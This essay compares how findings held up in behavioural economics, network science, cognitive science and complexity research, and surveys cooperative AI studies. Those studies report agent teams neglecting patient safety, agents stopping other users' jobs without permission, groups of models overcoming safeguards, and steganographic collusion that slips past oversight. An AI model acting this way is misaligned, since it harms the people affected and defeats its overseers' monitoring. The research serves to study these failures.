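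Eleven of the 18 results (61%) were significant again and in the same direction. If all the original estimates had been accurate, 16 or 17 should have met that standard. On average, the effects were 66% of their original size. Of the seven results that failed, four had effects close to zero and three came closer to succeeding. Results with stronger original evidence held up more often. Only one of the eight with an original p-value below 0.01 failed. A p-value that low means that data at least as extreme would occur less than 1% of the time if there were no effect.

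A similar project in psychology had replicated only 36% of its studies. Camerer and colleagues thought that experimental economists might do better because they pay participants according to their choices, do not deceive them, and publish their instructions. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from 18 studies. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 164 papers from 54 journals and succeeded with about half. The rate was 49% for psychology and 42.5% for economics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 24 economics papers could be any kind of quantitative research, so the 2016 figure may still be right for laboratory experiments in top journals, but it is poor evidence that economics as a whole is more reliable than psychology.

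### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people's behaviour shifts predictably, without removing options or changing the financial incentives much. A city might reword a letter about an unpaid fine or remind people to get vaccinated. More than 200 government teams now use behavioural science in this way. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared the results of two large American teams, known as "nudge units", with those in academic journals.

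The two units gave DellaVigna and Linos the results of every trial the units had run since 2015, most of which nobody had written up as a paper. DellaVigna and Linos kept the randomised trials that had a clear control group, a yes-or-no outcome and no financial incentives, and applied the same rules to the published trials. The sample details below come from the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020).

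| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The effects are in percentage points. If 17% of people normally responded to a letter, an average government nudge would raise the figure to a little over 18%.

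Small trials can exaggerate effects when researchers publish only their significant results. "Reliably" in the table means with 80% probability, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's random error). An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. A typical academic trial could reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points, so its estimate had to be at least 6.3 × 1.96/2.8, or about 4.4 points, to be significant. If the true effect were 1.4 points, the trial could report a significant benefit only by overestimating the effect at least threefold. For a typical nudge-unit trial, the threshold was less than 0.6 points, so such a trial could detect an effect of 1.4 points without exaggerating it.

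The published trials show signs of this kind of selection. More than four times as many had a best result just above the threshold for significance as just below it, and the nudge units' results showed no such jump. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos concluded that selective publication could account for the whole gap between the two averages. In the published version, they estimated that it accounts for about 70% of the gap and attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often used personal contact or changed how the options were presented, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

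Nudges did work in government, but less well than the journals had suggested. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' average effect, the median forecast was 4 percentage points. People who ran nudges for a living were much closer, at just under 2. The actual average of 1.4 points can still be worth having, since it means 14,000 more responses from a million letters that the government was going to send anyway. The average also leaves out changes to the default option, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they object, which tend to have larger effects. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes a similar loss of confidence in the wider field, where early enthusiasm faded after trials produced inconsistent results and smaller effects than people had expected.

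### The classic anomalies

Neither comparison tested the older findings that had made the field well known. Thaler described many of them in a series of journal columns on "anomalies", meaning observations that standard economic theory cannot easily explain. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and Imas (2025) returned to these columns to check whether the claims were still true.

The anomaly in the book's title comes from auctions. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson asked business students to bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, because the winner was usually someone who had guessed too high. Selective publication distorts research in much the same way, because the trials that overestimate a nudge's effect are the most likely to be published.

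Thaler and Imas reran the main laboratory experiments with online participants and released the instructions so that others could too. For evidence from markets, they repeated the analysis where possible using only data from after the original study. This is a demanding test, because nobody could have chosen the original method to fit data that did not yet exist. They report that all the critical conclusions have held up.

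One likely reason is that the effects were large. Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, which Thaler and Imas adapted from the book, gives two examples. People ask about twice as much to sell an object as they would pay to buy it, although standard theory predicts roughly equal prices. In experiments where each person gains by letting others pay for a shared benefit, about half contribute anyway, although theory predicts that nobody will if people are selfish. The size of such effects varies a lot between settings, but their direction has been stable.

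Thaler was checking his own columns, and the book covers only some of them. He and Imas dropped a chapter on odd seasonal patterns in share prices because nobody could explain them. Economists had also argued about the chosen anomalies for decades, which gave weak ones time to drop out. It is therefore not surprising that the anomalies in the book held up better than 18 recent papers. The foundations of behavioural economics look sound, but a new result from the field will probably shrink when somebody repeats the study, and may disappear.

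### Scale-free networks

Complexity researchers have few findings that travelled as far as the claim that most real networks are "scale-free". In a scale-free network, the fraction of members with *k* links follows a power law:

P(*k*) ∝ *k*^(−α)

The exponent α is often between 2 and 3. If it is 2.5, there are about 316 members with 10 links for every member with 100, and about 316 with 100 links for every member with 1,000. The ratio is the same at every scale, which is why these networks are called scale-free. Such a network has many members with few links and a few hubs with very many.

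Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported this pattern in three networks in 1999. They explained it by preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to link to members that already have many links. Holme (2019) writes in *Rare and everywhere* that their paper and earlier work by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz on "small-world" networks helped turn network researchers from different backgrounds into an interdisciplinary field. The boom in complexity institutes that Li Vigni links to network theory followed soon after.

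Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the claim on nearly 1,000 social, biological, technological, transport and information networks. They fitted a power law to each one, checked whether the fit was statistically plausible, and compared it with other distributions. The main alternative was the log-normal, which also allows for hubs but makes the largest ones scarcer. It fitted most networks as well as the power law or better. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, and only a handful of technological and biological networks seemed strongly so. In the 2018 preprint, 4% of the networks showed the strongest kind of evidence for a power law and 52% the weakest.

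The gap between 4% and 52% explains why network scientists could keep disagreeing. Holme argued that the topic need not be controversial if researchers adjusted their terminology. Someone who uses "scale-free" loosely, to mean that a few members have far more links than the rest, can still apply it to many networks. Other fields have taken the criticism into account without abandoning the idea. *Neuronal Graphs*, a guide for neuroscientists who map networks of brain cells, warns readers about the survey's findings but adds that the concept can still be useful.

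However, the claim is less exciting under the looser meaning. In standard models of an epidemic on a very large network with α between 2 and 3, a disease can spread however low its transmission rate. That prediction depends on the extreme hubs of a true power law, which a merely uneven network may not have.

Broido and Clauset's survey does not affect the mathematics of preferential attachment. A network that grows by Barabási and Albert's rule will develop a power law, whether or not many real networks grow that way. The Santa Fe Institute is among the paper's affiliations, so the criticism came partly from inside the field, which is to the field's credit.

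### Neural networks after cognitive science

In the 1980s, some cognitive scientists began to model the mind as a network of simple connected units, an approach called connectionism. Such a network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections until its answers improve, instead of following written rules. In 1986, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained one to produce the past tense of English verbs. At one stage it made mistakes like those of young children, who add "-ed" to irregular verbs that they previously got right.

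Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the model's stage of childlike errors came from how it was trained. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. This sudden change produced the errors, and children do not hear verbs in that order. Researchers still dispute whether the model explains how children learn.

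The methods lasted better. Also in 1986, Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a procedure called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. It works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. In a 1990 study in *Cognitive Science*, Jeffrey Elman used it to train a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. The network came to represent nouns and verbs differently, although the training data didn't label them.

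Today's language models also learn largely by predicting the next piece of text, and developers still train them by backpropagation, although the models have a different design and use vastly more data. By the time these systems became powerful, most of the people building them worked in computer science departments and technology companies. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Cognitive scientists share the credit for backpropagation with mathematicians and engineers, who had worked out versions of it earlier. Still, judging cognitive science only by its departments and journals would leave out one of its members' most influential contributions.

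### AI agents and the next model

Thaler and Imas suggest that human nature changes very slowly, if at all, so someone who repeats an economics experiment from 1985 can assume that people are much the same. Cooperative AI researchers can't assume this about AI agents, because developers replace their models every few months. Repeating an experiment on the same model checks whether the original result was a fluke, but repeating it on the next model is more useful.

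In *Aligning AI Teams*, Siddarth Srinivasan and three colleagues did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to the more capable Mythos Preview. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but the two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the others cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The experimenters wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

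Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents, but the size of the gap varied widely by model. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 16 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not consistently make worse teams. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

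Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a harm when they found one. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed a harm and tried to fix it. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how each run turned out, which could have biased the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

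The best remedy held up more consistently than the gap between teams and single agents. The project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system. Together, these steps brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 teams still trailed by 8 points on the news task. Group chats and ordinary reviews of each other's work were unreliable remedies.

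All the agents in that study were on the same side. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people, which is closer to the central concern of cooperative AI. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where users compete for something limited, such as computing time or a doctor's appointments. In each scenario, they compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everybody. They used up to five models from three developers and normally ran each arrangement 20 times.

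Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. Agents that could not send messages achieved 7%. In the clinic, agents had to book urgent patients into a full calendar and find new times for anyone they displaced. The table gives the percentage of urgent patients for whom they did both. The first three columns of figures cover scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, and the last covers scenarios where they all arrived in one.

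| Model | Coordinator, several calls | Team, several calls | Gap | Gap, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6 | 56.9 | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2 | 44.9 | 25.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3 | 67.9 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The gap runs in the same direction in every row, but its size in one condition is a poor predictor of its size in the other. GPT-5.6-sol had by far the largest gap when the facts were scattered and one of the smaller gaps when they were not.

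Particular kinds of bad behaviour varied even more. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. A researcher who tested only Opus 5 would have missed the problem.

Which remedies worked also depended on the setting. Adding a lead agent improved how teams shared the computing budget, as the safety lead had helped in *Aligning AI Teams*. When agents were placing a group food order or booking a trip, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference, and blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped much more. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. This shows that a large gap can come from something easy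 to change, but not that teams are better, because the coordinator did not have those instructions.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tests a simpler remedy. Identical agents that see the same information tend to make the same choice, and so crowd onto one resource. The experimenters gave each of the nine agents in a group a different number, which could lead them to choose differently. The average number of jobs completed, out of 8, rose from 6.00 to 7.25 with Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

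Only *Aligning AI Teams* follows a single developer's models over successive versions, and it tests teams with a common goal. *Worse Together* compares models of roughly the same age. Neither reruns a standard social dilemma, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, on successive generations of models. Such a study could use two tests that Paliskara and colleagues mention: GovSim, a 2024 test of whether agents can share a resource without exhausting it, and CoopEval, a 2026 test of arrangements that sustain cooperation. Even the newest results age quickly. Researchers were already testing Opus 5 before *Aligning AI Teams*, which covers older models, came out.

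### Which results should last longest

Theorems should last longest. In the repeated game described earlier, restraint is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least one half, and no new model can change that. But a theorem can lose relevance, as preferential attachment partly did when few real networks turned out to fit it. If future agents can read one another's code, for example, theorems that assume they cannot will still be true but apply to fewer cases.

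Test environments should come next. A simulated clinic works with any model that can use a calendar, and it remains informative until nearly every model does well or developers start training on it. But researchers may stop using it sooner because of the cost. A single run of all 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues are releasing takes a team of Opus 5 agents about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Few university groups can afford that for every new model.

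Measurements of how models behave should go out of date first, and the size of an effect should change before its direction does. If developers keep replacing models at the present rate, the gaps between teams and single agents measured in 2026 will probably be a poor guide to the models of 2028, even if teams still tend to do worse. Findings about remedies may last longer than these measurements, but not as long as the most durable findings. Making one agent responsible for the whole result has worked with several models, but it has already failed in one setting.

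Researchers could check this by running the sepsis, news and clinic tasks unchanged on at least three later generations of models from several developers. They would need to report every run, so that striking failures were not overrepresented. They should also write some new scenarios of the same kind, because a model that improves only on the old ones was probably trained on them. The prediction would be wrong if most of the gaps stayed within about ten points of their 2026 values, since measured behaviours would then be more durable than it allows. It would also be wrong if the environments stopped separating good models from bad ones while the old measurements still held.

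## A shared problem and a common model

A sound finding can still be of little use to researchers in another discipline. Psychologists and economists can build on each other's work only if they have a shared problem, a question that both recognise as the same and would accept an answer to. It also helps to have a common model, a formal description that both can use to state and compare their results. The three older fields differed in what their researchers shared at the start. Behavioural economists had a theory to test, cognitive scientists had a premise about the mind, and the founders of the Santa Fe Institute had a tool.

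### Behavioural economics: a theory to test

Suppose a woman can toss a fair coin, winning $110 on heads and losing $100 on tails. The expected value of the bet is its average result:

0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = +5

If she cared only about the average, she would accept. Many people turn such bets down, and economists explained this with expected utility theory, their standard account of choice under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome by its utility, or worth to them, and an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. One common version sets utility equal to the logarithm of a person's total wealth, *W*. The woman should then accept if (*W* + 110)(*W* − 100) is greater than *W*², which holds whenever she owns more than $1,100. So with log utility, the theory can't explain why people with even modest savings turn the bet down.

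Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory replaces total wealth with gains and losses, measured from a reference point that is usually what the person has now. In 1992 they estimated how much people value a gain or loss of *x* dollars:

value of a gain = *x*^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The exponent makes each extra dollar count for slightly less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain. Winning $110 is worth 110^0.88, or about 62.6, and losing $100 is worth −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129.5. With equal weights on the two results, the bet is worth

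0.5 × 62.6 − 0.5 × 129.5 ≈ −33.5

The woman refuses, and would keep refusing until the prize reached about $251. The full 1992 theory also adjusts the probabilities, but here that only changes the total to about −32.

An economist could explain her refusal by assuming that her utility levels off faster than a logarithm does, but this assumption has absurd consequences. If she refuses the bet, gaining $110 would add no more to her utility than losing $100 would take away, so a dollar at the top of that $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. If she would refuse the same bet however rich she became, the worth of a dollar must fall by at least another eleventh with every further $210. Once she was $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that such a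 person would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

Economists' own theory already predicted whether she would take the bet, so they could not dismiss the gap as a matter for psychologists. If Kahneman and Tversky had reported only that people feel anxious before they gamble, an economist could have called it an interesting fact about another subject. Prospect theory also kept the familiar form of expected utility, a sum of values multiplied by weights, so economists could see which parts had changed and test each one.

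The two theories also disagree about the effect of wording. Suppose the woman starts with $100 less, and somebody offers her a choice between a certain $100 and a coin toss for $210 or nothing. She would end up with the same amounts as before, so under expected utility theory her choice should not change. Under prospect theory, if she thinks of the certain $100 as a gain, it is worth 57.5 to her and the toss is worth 55.3, so she only slightly prefers the $100. Raising the prize by $10 would be enough to make her take the toss, whereas in the original version the prize had to more than double.

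That example also shows a weakness in the common model, because prospect theory does not fix the reference point. If the woman already thinks of the $100 as hers, the toss again threatens her with a loss and she should refuse it firmly. A researcher who chooses the reference point after seeing her decision can explain either choice. The model also leaves out some questions, such as Herbert Simon's question of how people search for options and when they stop. Both formulas start from a complete list of options, so a researcher with Simon's question had nothing to compare with the economists' answer.

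### Cognitive science: a premise about the mind

Cognitive scientists started from the premise that cognition is computation. On this view, thinking means operating on internal representations, much as a program operates on stored data. A program could then serve as a theory of thinking for several disciplines to examine.

Most readers stumble at the last word of "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they have taken "raced" as the main verb, when the sentence is about a horse that somebody raced past the barn. A linguist can show that the sentence is grammatical, and a psychologist can measure how long readers pause at "fell". A computer scientist can write a program that picks the likeliest structure as it reads each word and goes back when that structure fails. If the program goes back at the same words where people pause, it connects the linguist's grammar to the psychologist's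 measurements, and both researchers can identify its flaws.

In a 1978 report on the state of the art for the Sloan Foundation, a committee described the field's common objective as discovering what the mind can represent and compute, and how the brain does it. The report also contained the best-known picture of the premise, a hexagon with one of the six founding disciplines at each corner. Lines between the corners stood for joint research that already existed. In 2003, George Miller counted 11 of the 15 possible lines. For example, psycholinguistics joined psychology to linguistics, and studies of the brain's evolution joined anthropology to neuroscience.

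Each line joined only two disciplines, so the hexagon was evidence of many problems shared by pairs of disciplines, not of one problem shared by all six. For example, an anthropologist could accept the whole diagram and still have no use for a program that parses sentences.

The disciplines also used the same words for different things. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, the amount of information in a message depends on how many other messages the sender could have sent, and its meaning is irrelevant. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit whether it decides who makes lunch or who goes to war. Psychologists who described the mind as "processing information" usually did care about meaning. They also hoped that Noam Chomsky's grammars would show how people produce and understand sentences, but they eventually realised that he was interested in the structure of language itself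 rather than the mental steps involved in using it.

The connectionists of the 1980s still held that brains compute, but their networks didn't use the symbols and rules of earlier programs, so researchers disagreed about what kind of computation the mind performs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system of symbols and rules explains this easily, because the two sentences have the same parts and grammar. A network might learn one sentence without the other, so its designers would have to explain why people never do. Connectionists answered that networks could learn this structure through training. Today's language models support that answer, because they handle both sentences without built-in grammatical rules, but they don't show that people learn the same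 way.

Embodied cognition was a more serious challenge, because some of its supporters doubted that cognition is computation at all. They argued that much intelligent behaviour comes from the way a body interacts with its surroundings. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder illustrated a related idea with James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. An engineer could do this with a device that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the steam valve. Watt's governor does it without calculating anything. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, and a linkage then closes the valve. If the mind works more like the governor than like the computing device, the premise that cognition is computation is wrong, not just incomplete.

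No experiment could settle the dispute. A programmer can write a program to imitate almost any behaviour, so the claim that cognition is computation rules out very little, and an experiment that discredited one program would not discredit the claim. Expected utility theory, by contrast, rules out particular choices between gambles, so experiments could count against it. Researchers who no longer found the computational claim useful had no result to accept or refute and could return to their own disciplines, which is roughly what Núñez and colleagues think many of them did.

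### Complex systems research: a tool and a very broad topic

According to Li Vigni, the founders of the Santa Fe Institute, in their meetings from 1982 to 1984, agreed only that they wanted to use computers to encourage interdisciplinary research. They disagreed about the institute's size, scope and topic. Some wanted to study artificial intelligence, a few preferred cognitive science, and others favoured the life sciences.

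Two of the people involved later gave different accounts of how the group arrived at complex systems. In *My Part in an Origin Story*, Stephen Wolfram describes an October 1984 workshop where a couple of dozen men, mostly in their sixties, were planning what amounted to a new university. Wolfram, then 25, asked what they would do if they raised only a few million dollars instead of hundreds of millions. George Cowan, who was running the meeting, asked him for a suggestion, and Wolfram proposed concentrating on "Complex Systems Theory".

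The physicist Murray Gell-Mann told a different story in an interview recorded in 1997, Web of Stories' *Research and study at Santa Fe. The founding workshops*. He had hoped the institute would find a great synthesis comparable to plate tectonics, but nobody knew what it would be. The organisers invited excellent speakers to the workshops, which he remembered as taking place in November and December. They were surprised to find that most of the talks were about simplicity and complexity, and a great many about evolution, learning and adaptation. Both accounts rely on memory, and both may be partly right, since a good name and a visible overlap between the talks would each have helped.

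The group's central idea became the "complex adaptive system", a system whose parts change their behaviour in response to experience. In *Complexity II* (1992), Philip Anderson, a physicist and an officer of the institute's science board, gave biological populations, economies, immune systems and certain computer programs as examples. He wrote that the institute's members consciously used this common theme to keep their different projects in contact. Gell-Mann's longer list, in Edge's *Plectics*, included the origin of life, human languages and the rise and fall of cultures. The category was broad enough to give everybody a reason to attend the same workshop, but it did not give an immunologist and an economist a question that either could answer for the other.

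Narrower questions did better. In one project that Anderson describes, programs competed in a tournament to buy and sell in a simulated auction. The organisers could rank the programs by profit, a measure that economists and computer scientists both accepted. A very simple program won by waiting until other traders had almost agreed on a price and then taking the deal. The result puzzled economists as well as programmers, because the winner relied on other traders to find the price, and a market full of such programs would hardly function.

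Until the mid-1990s, the institute's leaders also sought a general theory of complex adaptive systems. In the *Scientific American* article *From Complexity to Perplexity*, the journalist John Horgan (1995) asked whether such a theory was possible and reported that some of the institute's own researchers had doubts. According to Li Vigni, Horgan called complexity science "flaky" and the institute "fact-free", and the effect was enormous. The institute's board and scientific advisers made several changes, some people had to leave, and the institute officially gave up the general theory. Since some researchers already had doubts, the article may have hastened a decision that the institute's members would have reached anyway.

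The researchers turned to theories of particular phenomena that occur in several kinds of system, such as contagion, ageing and the growth of cities. One of these projects nearly had the kind of common target that behavioural economists had. In 1996, according to Web of Stories, the physicist Geoffrey West began working with the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist on how an animal's energy use depends on its size. Measurements suggested that energy use rises with body mass to the power of about three quarters, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another would need 1,000 times as much energy. If energy use were proportional to surface area, the exponent would be two thirds and the heavier animal would need only about 460 times as much. West, Brown and Enquist derived the three-quarters rule from the geometry of the branching vessels that supply the body. Biologists still argue about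 the exponent, but they can argue about it with physicists because both can check the same measurements.

Computers were not much help in finding a general theory. Horgan argues in *The Chaoplexity Delusion* that more powerful computers give scientists more ways to model reality, which weakens their faith that they will arrive at one true description. This fits Li Vigni's finding that complexity researchers have applied almost all of their methods to almost every kind of system, from magnets to voters. Modeling a forest fire and an election with the same method does not show that they have the same cause. The breadth of the label also put some researchers off. A biophysicist told Li Vigni about a project whose members refused to put "complexity" in the title because the word was "too oversold".

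### Four capabilities for cooperation

Cooperative AI began by asking how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, a more definite question than the Santa Fe founders had. Dafoe and colleagues also gave evidence for their complaint that machine learning researchers had concentrated on contests. If two players each have two choices and rank the outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interests in common. Yet when machine learning papers cited multi-agent research, 10–15% of the citations were to work on pure conflict, such as chess, compared with 2% for economics papers. These figures come from a rough keyword search, and even in machine learning most of the citations were to other kinds of work. Still, Donald Campbell's argument about neglected topics lacked evidence of this sort.

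Dafoe and colleagues organised the research around four capabilities. They used the examples of self-driving cars and pandemic preparation to show that the same four matter at very different scales.

| Capability | For a self-driving car | For governments before a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Has the pedestrian looking at a phone noticed the car? | What division of the costs will other countries see as fair? |
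| Communication | Can the car warn the vehicles behind it about debris? | Will countries share reliable news of an outbreak? |
| Commitment | If another driver makes room, will the car keep moving and not stay in that lane? | Will countries still share supplies once the crisis begins? |
| Institutions | Which road charges would leave drivers better off? | What kind of body could coordinate them and have their trust? |

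The table suggests why several disciplines might contribute. Psychologists study how people infer one another's beliefs, economists and lawyers study promises and contracts, and political scientists study institutions. However, treating a lane change and a vaccine agreement as versions of the same problem is an assumption. A proof about when promises are credible could apply to both, but a finding about how drivers interpret a flashing light would probably apply only to the lane change.

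The capabilities also have harmful uses. An agent that understands what another fears can threaten it more effectively, and a threat works only if the agent can commit to carrying it out. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some cooperative skills are close to coercive ones and that a group can cooperate in order to exclude others. More capability therefore does not always increase joint welfare, and a researcher who improves one of the four capabilities still has to show that the agents used it well.

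The founders had asked for a precise scope, but newcomers did not find one. In *Cooperative AI*, a post about what had been confusing at first, a Cooperative AI Foundation staff member listed six different descriptions of the field, all of which appear in the founding agenda. Some cover any AI research that helps solve cooperation problems, while others are about building machine agents with particular skills. The staff member concluded that people in the field had not agreed on a definition, and in a later comment put more emphasis on mixed-motive settings, where the parties' goals are neither the same nor completely opposed.

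### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues organised their 2025 report around what can go wrong. They distinguish three kinds of failure by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together, as in the report's driving experiment. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although they ought to compete. The report also describes seven factors that can lead to these failures.

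| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | One of the report's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide what they know, or cannot share it | Agents learn to manipulate a financial market |
| Network effects | A small change in the links between agents alters the whole group | Falsehoods and biases spread through a chain of AI systems |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards undesirable behaviour | Cooperation fails to evolve among language-model agents |
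| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | The 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or cannot withdraw dangerous ones | Automated systems for military retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has | Several safe models together overcome safeguards |
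| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new openings for attackers | A malicious input spreads from agent to agent |

Information and commitment also appear in the 2020 agenda. Network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics come mostly from complexity research and evolutionary biology, and have no clear counterpart among the four capabilities. Hammond and colleagues say that they went beyond game theory, and that the seven factors may overlap or leave something out. This makes the list a good checklist for an engineer but less useful as a common model, because it does not show how to compare the harm from an unstable network with the harm from a broken promise. Other researchers have not settled on the same categories. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* cites the seven factors but describes the dangers under its own headings,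 including leaks of private information between agents.

### A population of agents as the problem

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since raised a different problem in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a single model. They argue that it could instead be a "patchwork" of less general agents that pass work to one another. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends and a fourth combine the results. They argue this partly because a cheap specialist is often good enough and few customers will pay for the most capable model every time. If they are right, developers who test each agent separately could miss the moment when the group becomes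 generally capable.

They propose governing such a population with markets whose rules encourage safe behaviour. The idea builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which calls an economy of AI agents a "sandbox economy" and classifies such economies by whether somebody designed them and how freely they trade with the human economy. Many of Tomašev and colleagues' proposed rules come from economics textbooks. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee, because it makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent that takes on a risky task would first deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents certified as safe would command higher prices, because safety checks cost money and careful agents might otherwise lose customers to careless ones.

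Market design is the first of four layers of protection. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and regulation. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the layers work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. If the failures are independent, all four miss an event one time in 10,000. But a single flaw, such as a weakness in an AI model that every layer relies on, might disable all four for one event in 100. The combined failure rate would then be at least 100 times as high.

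Tomašev and colleagues think that many agents could be easier to govern than one very capable system, because overseers can observe transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret a single model's internal reasoning. This depends on the transactions being what they seem. Hammond and colleagues list steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, as a form of collusion, and agents that used it could follow the market's rules while secretly coordinating. Nobody has yet tried the market proposal at scale, so it is too early to say whether the easier oversight would outweigh the risk of hidden collusion. The proposal also changes the field's central problem, because regulators would want to stop thousands of agents from coordinating secretly. They may need the same theory of communication as a researcher who wants two agents to cooperate, but the coordination that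 the researcher hopes to see in an experiment would be a failure for the regulator.

### What counts as a good result?

Computer scientists had met this difficulty before cooperative AI had a name. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) reviewed research on agents that learn while other agents are learning too. They found at least five aims, which researchers often left unstated and mixed together, so their results were hard to compare. Some researchers used learning procedures to calculate the stable outcomes of a game, others wanted to describe how people learn, and others asked which learning rules would be stable when used against each other. The rest designed agents, either to work as a team with a single goal or to maximize their own rewards.

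An agent can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. One common standard is "no regret", which an agent meets if, in the long run, no single action would have earned it more against the moves its opponents actually made. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, grabbing earns more against any given set of moves, so an agent with no regret must learn to grab. Two such agents would both meet the standard and leave their principals badly off. The standard ignores how an agent's choice now might affect what the other does later.

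Shoham and colleagues give a small game in which that possibility determines the result. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns one more point by choosing Down, whatever the column player does. But a column player who sees Down repeatedly will learn to choose Left, which gives the row player 2. If the row player persists with Up instead, the column player will learn to choose Right, which gives the row player 3. Both players do better because the row player has taught as well as learned. Methods that work for one agent in a fixed environment don't account for this teaching.

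The central question of cooperative AI is how agents with different goals can do well together, and none of the five aims quite matches it. Shoham and colleagues expected others to add to their list, and the 2020 agenda can be read as an addition. They also warned that the formal argument for expected utility does not extend naturally from one decision-maker to several, so cooperative AI researchers cannot simply adopt the model that worked so well for behavioural economists.

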